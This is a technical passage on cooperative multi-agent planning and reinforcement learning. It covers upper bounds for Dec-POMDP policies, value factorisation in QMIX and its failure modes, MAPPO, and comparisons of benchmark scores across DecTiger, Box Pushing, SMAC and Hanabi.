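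The short memory can lower the score. In eight-step DecTiger, the planner scored 8.36 with at most three remembered sounds, while the optimum is about 12.22. For 50 steps it scored 81.0, but the agents could score about 84.9 by following the best three-step policy 15 times and then the best five-step policy once.

For ten-step Box Pushing, the planner scored 224.28 and RS-CPI scored 223.78. Both scores, and the one from the sequential planner of Peralez and colleagues, are above the limit implied by FB-HSVI's result. Koops, Junges and Jansen checked their scores with a second program, so the discrepancy probably comes from FB-HSVI's figure or from the version of the problem it solved.

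### How far from optimal can a policy be?

To show how far a policy could fall short of optimal, a planner needs an upper bound on the optimal value. In heuristic search, the bound computed by assuming that the agents see the state at every step is often too loose, and the tighter bounds take too much computation over long horizons.

Koops, Junges and Jansen compute a bound by assuming that the team learns the state only every *r* steps. The most reward the team can expect after learning the state depends only on that state and the time left, so the planner can calculate it separately for each state and add it as a final reward to an *r*-step problem. Like the other bounds, the result is never below the optimal value.

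Suppose that after three steps of six-step DecTiger, the agents learn where the tiger is. They can earn at most 5.19 before that and 16 afterwards, for example by opening the correct door together and then listening twice. This gives an upper bound of 21.19. The true optimum is 10.38, and the bound would be 120 if the agents saw the tiger at every step.

A tighter version shares all the observations after *r* steps but reveals the state one step later. The agents then have to choose one more joint action without seeing the state, so the planner computes

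max over **a** of Σ b(s) · Q(s, **a**)

where *b* is their joint belief and Q(s, **a**) is an upper bound on what they can still earn if they take **a** in state *s*. A larger *r* usually gives a tighter bound, but it also makes the subproblems longer. With r = 5, the planner often reached its 16-gigabyte memory limit.

The table sets the scores for 100 steps against the best upper bounds that Koops, Junges and Jansen list:

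| Problem | Memory-bounded dynamic programming | Genetic search | Recent observations only | RS-CPI | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing | 2112.05 | 2420.3 | 2433.5 | 2352.18 | 2453.4 |
| DecTiger | Not reported | 169.3 | 170.9 | 120.30 | 206.4 |
| Mars Rover | Not reported | Not reported | 234.1 | 252.63 | 265.7 |

The best Box Pushing policy is within 1% of the optimum. A bound that assumes the agents see the state at every step would be 2628.1, which would guarantee only that the policy is within about 7.5%. On Mars Rover, the sequential planner's score of 255.18 is within 4% of the bound, which here comes from RS-MAA∗.

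For DecTiger, the gap is 17%, and we can't tell from these figures how much of it comes from a suboptimal policy and how much from a loose bound. Revealing the tiger's location every few steps raises the bound a lot because knowing it would help the agents a great deal. In Box Pushing, revealing the state changes the bound very little, probably because the robots return to a known starting position whenever they deliver a box.

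### Why this doesn't contradict the hardness results

Finding even an epsilon-optimal policy is NEXP-hard, but that result applies to planners that guarantee a small error on every problem. Koops, Junges and Jansen guarantee no particular error in advance, and learn the gap between their policy's value and their bound only after computing both. Box Pushing is also a single model with 100 states, whereas the hardness proofs use a family of models that grow with the horizon.

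On the tiling problem, this method could fail completely. If the agents learn the state just before they name their tiles, as in the simpler version of the construction, they know how their cells relate and can name two compatible tiles without following any overall tiling. As long as some pair of tiles satisfies each rule, the upper bound is 0 whether or not the puzzle has a solution. With the larger penalty, the best policy for an unsolvable puzzle earns −2 or less, so a gap of at least 2 would remain even if the planner had found that policy. To close the gap, the planner would have to prove that no valid tiling exists.

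## What does multi-agent reinforcement learning gain and give up on these problems?

The planners described so far start from a model of the problem. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents instead improve their policies by attempting the task many times, usually in a simulator. This lets them tackle problems with far too many states to list, such as video game battles, but doesn't guarantee that the resulting policies are close to optimal.

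### How learning avoids enumeration

A learner represents its policy as a neural network and adjusts the network's weights after each batch of games. It never lists the possible policies, and it trains only on the histories that come up in play.

Many learners use a recurrent network to cope with long histories. At each step, the network updates its memory, a fixed-length list of numbers, by combining it with the latest observation. The memory stays the same size, say 128 numbers, whether the game lasts ten steps or a thousand. The network resembles a finite-state controller, except that the agent learns what to remember. Unlike lossless clustering, it can discard information that an optimal policy would need.

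Agents with the same actions and types of observation can also share one network, so that each learns from the others' experience. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) adds each agent's number to the network's input so that agents can still take different roles.

The simplest approach is for each agent to learn alone. In independent Q-learning, an agent estimates Q(*h*, *a*), the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* after history *h*, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. But its partners are learning too, so the value of an action keeps changing. Rashid and colleagues note that independent Q-learning is therefore not guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration.

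Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use the true state and every agent's observations. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone, as a Dec-POMDP requires.

### QMIX

QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues developed, learns one value for the whole team and arranges it so that each agent can find its part of the best joint action by itself. Each agent has a network that computes Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) from its own history. A mixing network combines these into a team value, Q_tot, subject to the condition

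∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*

Raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value, Q_tot. Suppose we start from any joint action and switch agent 1 to the action with the highest Q₁, then do the same for agent 2, and so on. No switch lowers Q_tot, and we end with the same joint action wherever we start, so that joint action has the highest Q_tot. With ten agents and ten actions each, we find it by comparing 100 individual action values instead of ten billion joint ones.

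To enforce the condition, QMIX makes all the mixing network's weights zero or positive. A second set of networks computes those weights from the true state, so the state can affect the team value in any way. After each sampled game, the algorithm adjusts all the networks to reduce

(r + γ max Q_tot(next step) − Q_tot(this step))²

where *r* is the team's reward and γ is the discount factor. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network.

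An earlier method, value decomposition networks, simply adds up the agents' values. Rashid and colleagues compare the two on small games, including these:

| | Game 1: agent 2 plays A | Game 1: agent 2 plays B | Game 2: agent 2 plays A | Game 2: agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

A sum of the agents' separate values can't represent game 1, because it would give both diagonals of the payoff table the same total, and they add up to 8 and 2. QMIX can represent the game, because action B is better than action A for each agent whatever the other does. When agent 1 could choose between game 1 and a certain reward of 7, value decomposition estimated the best outcome of game 1 at 6.51, so the agent chose the 7. QMIX correctly estimated that outcome at 8 and earned that reward.

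QMIX can't represent game 2 because its monotonic mix requires a single ranking of agent 1's actions, whatever agent 2 does. In this game, agent 1 should play A if agent 2 plays A, and B if agent 2 plays B. If the agents try all four joint actions equally often, the closest monotonic fit replaces the 2 and both 1s with 4/3 but keeps the 8, so QMIX still chooses the best joint action.

### When the wrong action is stable

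Larger penalties for failing to coordinate can make QMIX settle on the wrong action. Take the earlier game in which the team earns 2 if both agents play *a*, 6 if both play *b* and −10 if they differ. The closest monotonic fit depends on how often the agents try each action:

| Joint action | True reward | Fit if they try all four equally often | Fit if each plays *a* 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
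| Both play *a* | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| They differ | −10 | −6 | −9.16 |
| Both play *b* | 6 | 6 | −9.16 |

Agents that explore evenly will find the payoff of 6. If they already favour *a*, they rarely see both play *b*, so the fit is less accurate for that pair of actions. The fit then ranks *a* highest for both agents, and they keep playing *a*.

Tao, Wang and colleagues call a joint action like this a stable point, because training that starts there stays there (*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They find related faults in three successors to QMIX. With WQMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not stable. QPLEX can have several suboptimal stable points, and ResQ can find the best joint action and then lose it. Their method trains in rounds, counting only improvements on the previous round's choice. *Beyond Monotonicity*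 (2025) instead drops the monotonic condition and reports better results than QMIX-style methods, but its proof covers only problems with a single state.

Private information causes a further difficulty. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the principle behind QMIX, individual-global-max, which requires the agents' separate best actions to form the best joint action. In the two-bit CHSH game, the true values can't satisfy this at every pair of bits, because the agents would then win every time, and no pair of local policies can do that.

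### MAPPO

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes its two networks. The actor turns an agent's own observations into action probabilities. The critic predicts the team's future reward and is needed only in training, so its input can include the true state. In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic receives only the agent's own observations.

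After a batch of games, the algorithm computes an advantage, A, for each action taken. This measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. It then changes the actor to increase the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within the given limits. A small bonus for randomness encourages exploration. Suppose an action had probability 0.5 and turned out well. With ε = 0.2, raising its probability to 0.6 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing.

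Yu and colleagues suggest that small policy updates are especially useful in teams, because each agent's best policy changes when its partners change theirs. They recommend keeping ε below 0.2 and reusing each batch at most ten times on hard tasks.

MAPPO doesn't require monotonic values, but it can still converge to a suboptimal policy. In the game with rewards of 2 and 6, if both agents play *a* 90% of the time, each one's best reply is *a*, so their updates make *a* even more likely.

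### No guarantee and no upper bound

Neither QMIX nor MAPPO guarantees an optimal joint policy for Dec-POMDPs in general, and neither computes an upper bound on the optimal value. The learning guarantees that Liu and Zhang prove require agents to share information, among other conditions. The rules of a game sometimes provide an upper bound. In the card game Hanabi, the maximum score is 25, so a team that averages 24 is within 4% of the best possible average. A 60% win rate in a battle game is harder to judge, because some of the battles may be unwinnable.

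In their one-hour tests of the sequential planner, Peralez and colleagues also ran two simple learners, independent Q-learning and independent actor-critic, on a single processor core. These are the results for 100 steps:

| Problem | Independent actor-critic | Independent Q-learning | Sequential planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | −184.71 | −165.42 | 170.91 |
| Box Pushing | 599.97 | 560.16 | 2366.21 |
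| Mars Rover | 152.52 | 124.73 | 255.18 |
| Small grid | 56.92 | 47.79 | 78.37 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 92.34 | 94.32 | 94.35 |
| Recycling robots | 308.40 | 308.72 | 308.79 |
| Broadcast channel | 90.20 | 90.20 | 90.76 |

On DecTiger, the learners barely beat the −200 that agents get by always listening. With five agents and ten steps, the learners scored −126.62 and −131.91, much worse than the −20 from always listening.

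DecTiger is hard to learn from scratch. If agent 2 acts at random, agent 1 loses 31.3 on average at the first step by listening and 53.7 by opening a door, so it learns to listen. To do better, each agent has to remember what it heard, and the two have to open doors at the same time. Neither helps much without the other.

Independent Q-learning can also fall further behind the planner when the task is longer. On Box Pushing with 10 steps, it scored 223.48, almost as much as the planner's 224.26. With 20 steps, it scored 254.41 and the planner scored 470.43.

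These results don't show that stronger learners would fail. Neither learner uses centralised training, and an hour on one core is very little compute for this kind of method. The planner also had the exact model, which the learners lacked.

### Scores on larger problems

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues introduced, up to 27 agents each control one unit in a battle and see only what is nearby. On many of the original maps, a team could do well by following a fixed sequence of actions, because every battle started in much the same way. SMACv2 therefore randomises the units and their starting positions. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one scenario in which each unit has a 0.45 probability of being a Marine, 0.45 of being a Marauder, and 0.1 of being a Medivac, which heals other units.

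*MAGIC* (2026) reports that QMIX won 36.8% of five-against-five SMACv2 battles between Protoss teams, MAPPO won 47.5%, and the paper's new method won 66.5%, averaged over five training runs. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports shorter training runs, in which QMIX won 26% of such battles after 2.9 million steps and only 5% with ten units against eleven after 1.6 million steps.

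Results for the same method vary widely between papers. These are win rates on two of the original maps:

| Battle | Method | Yu and colleagues | *MAGIC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | QMIX | 84.4% | 48.2% |
| | MAPPO | 100% | 54.8% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | QMIX | 9.4% | 58.6% |
| | MAPPO | 88.3% | 71.2% |

Training settings could easily account for differences of this size. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did best on 22 of 23 maps when it used each batch of data whole. With the batches split into four, it failed on every map they selected for that test.

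In Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own, so they have to give each other hints. Yu and colleagues trained teams for up to ten billion steps. With two players, MAPPO scored 23.89 on average and IPPO 24.00. With five, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75, so the centralised critic helped the larger team.

### Do the benchmarks need memory?

A high score shows that agents can handle private information only if the task requires it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested this on 37 scenarios. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory, ten times each, and checked whether memory significantly raised the score. They also measured whether one agent's information helped to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate itself knew:

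| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helped | A teammate's information helped prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments (simple movement and signalling tasks) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX (a faster version of SMAC), original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax (agents control parts of one robot) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked (cooking together) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
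| Overcooked V2 (adds hidden information) | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios. Five of the others are the original Overcooked layouts, where agents can see everything, so the fairer figure is 16 out of 32.

Even that may understate how often memory is useful. An agent with memory can always ignore it, so the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best one without. Yet agents with memory scored lower on nine of the 11 Overcooked V2 layouts, which suggests that they were harder to train. The test shows whether IPPO and MAPPO benefited from memory, not whether an optimal team would. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms could give different results, and they conclude that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi.

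The prediction results are harder to interpret. A memoryless agent's action depends only on its current observation and chance, and a recurrent agent's also depends on its memory. The test already accounts for these, so a teammate's information should add nothing. The positive results therefore probably come from errors in estimating the measure with limited data, so they are weak evidence that a task requires agents to reason about their teammates.

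An earlier experiment gives a clearer picture. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), four agents earned rewards for predicting one another's actions. Some of them were "blind", with no observations at all. The researchers then replaced two agents in each trained team with unfamiliar partners that followed fixed patterns:

| Agents | Score with original team | Score with two unfamiliar partners |
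|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did well because the team had settled on predictable actions. This is a valid solution to a Dec-POMDP, since agents can agree on their policies in advance, but it makes the game a poor test of reasoning from observations. When the researchers trained agents from scratch alongside partners whose patterns started at a random point, agents with memory learned to predict the partners' actions, but blind agents did not.
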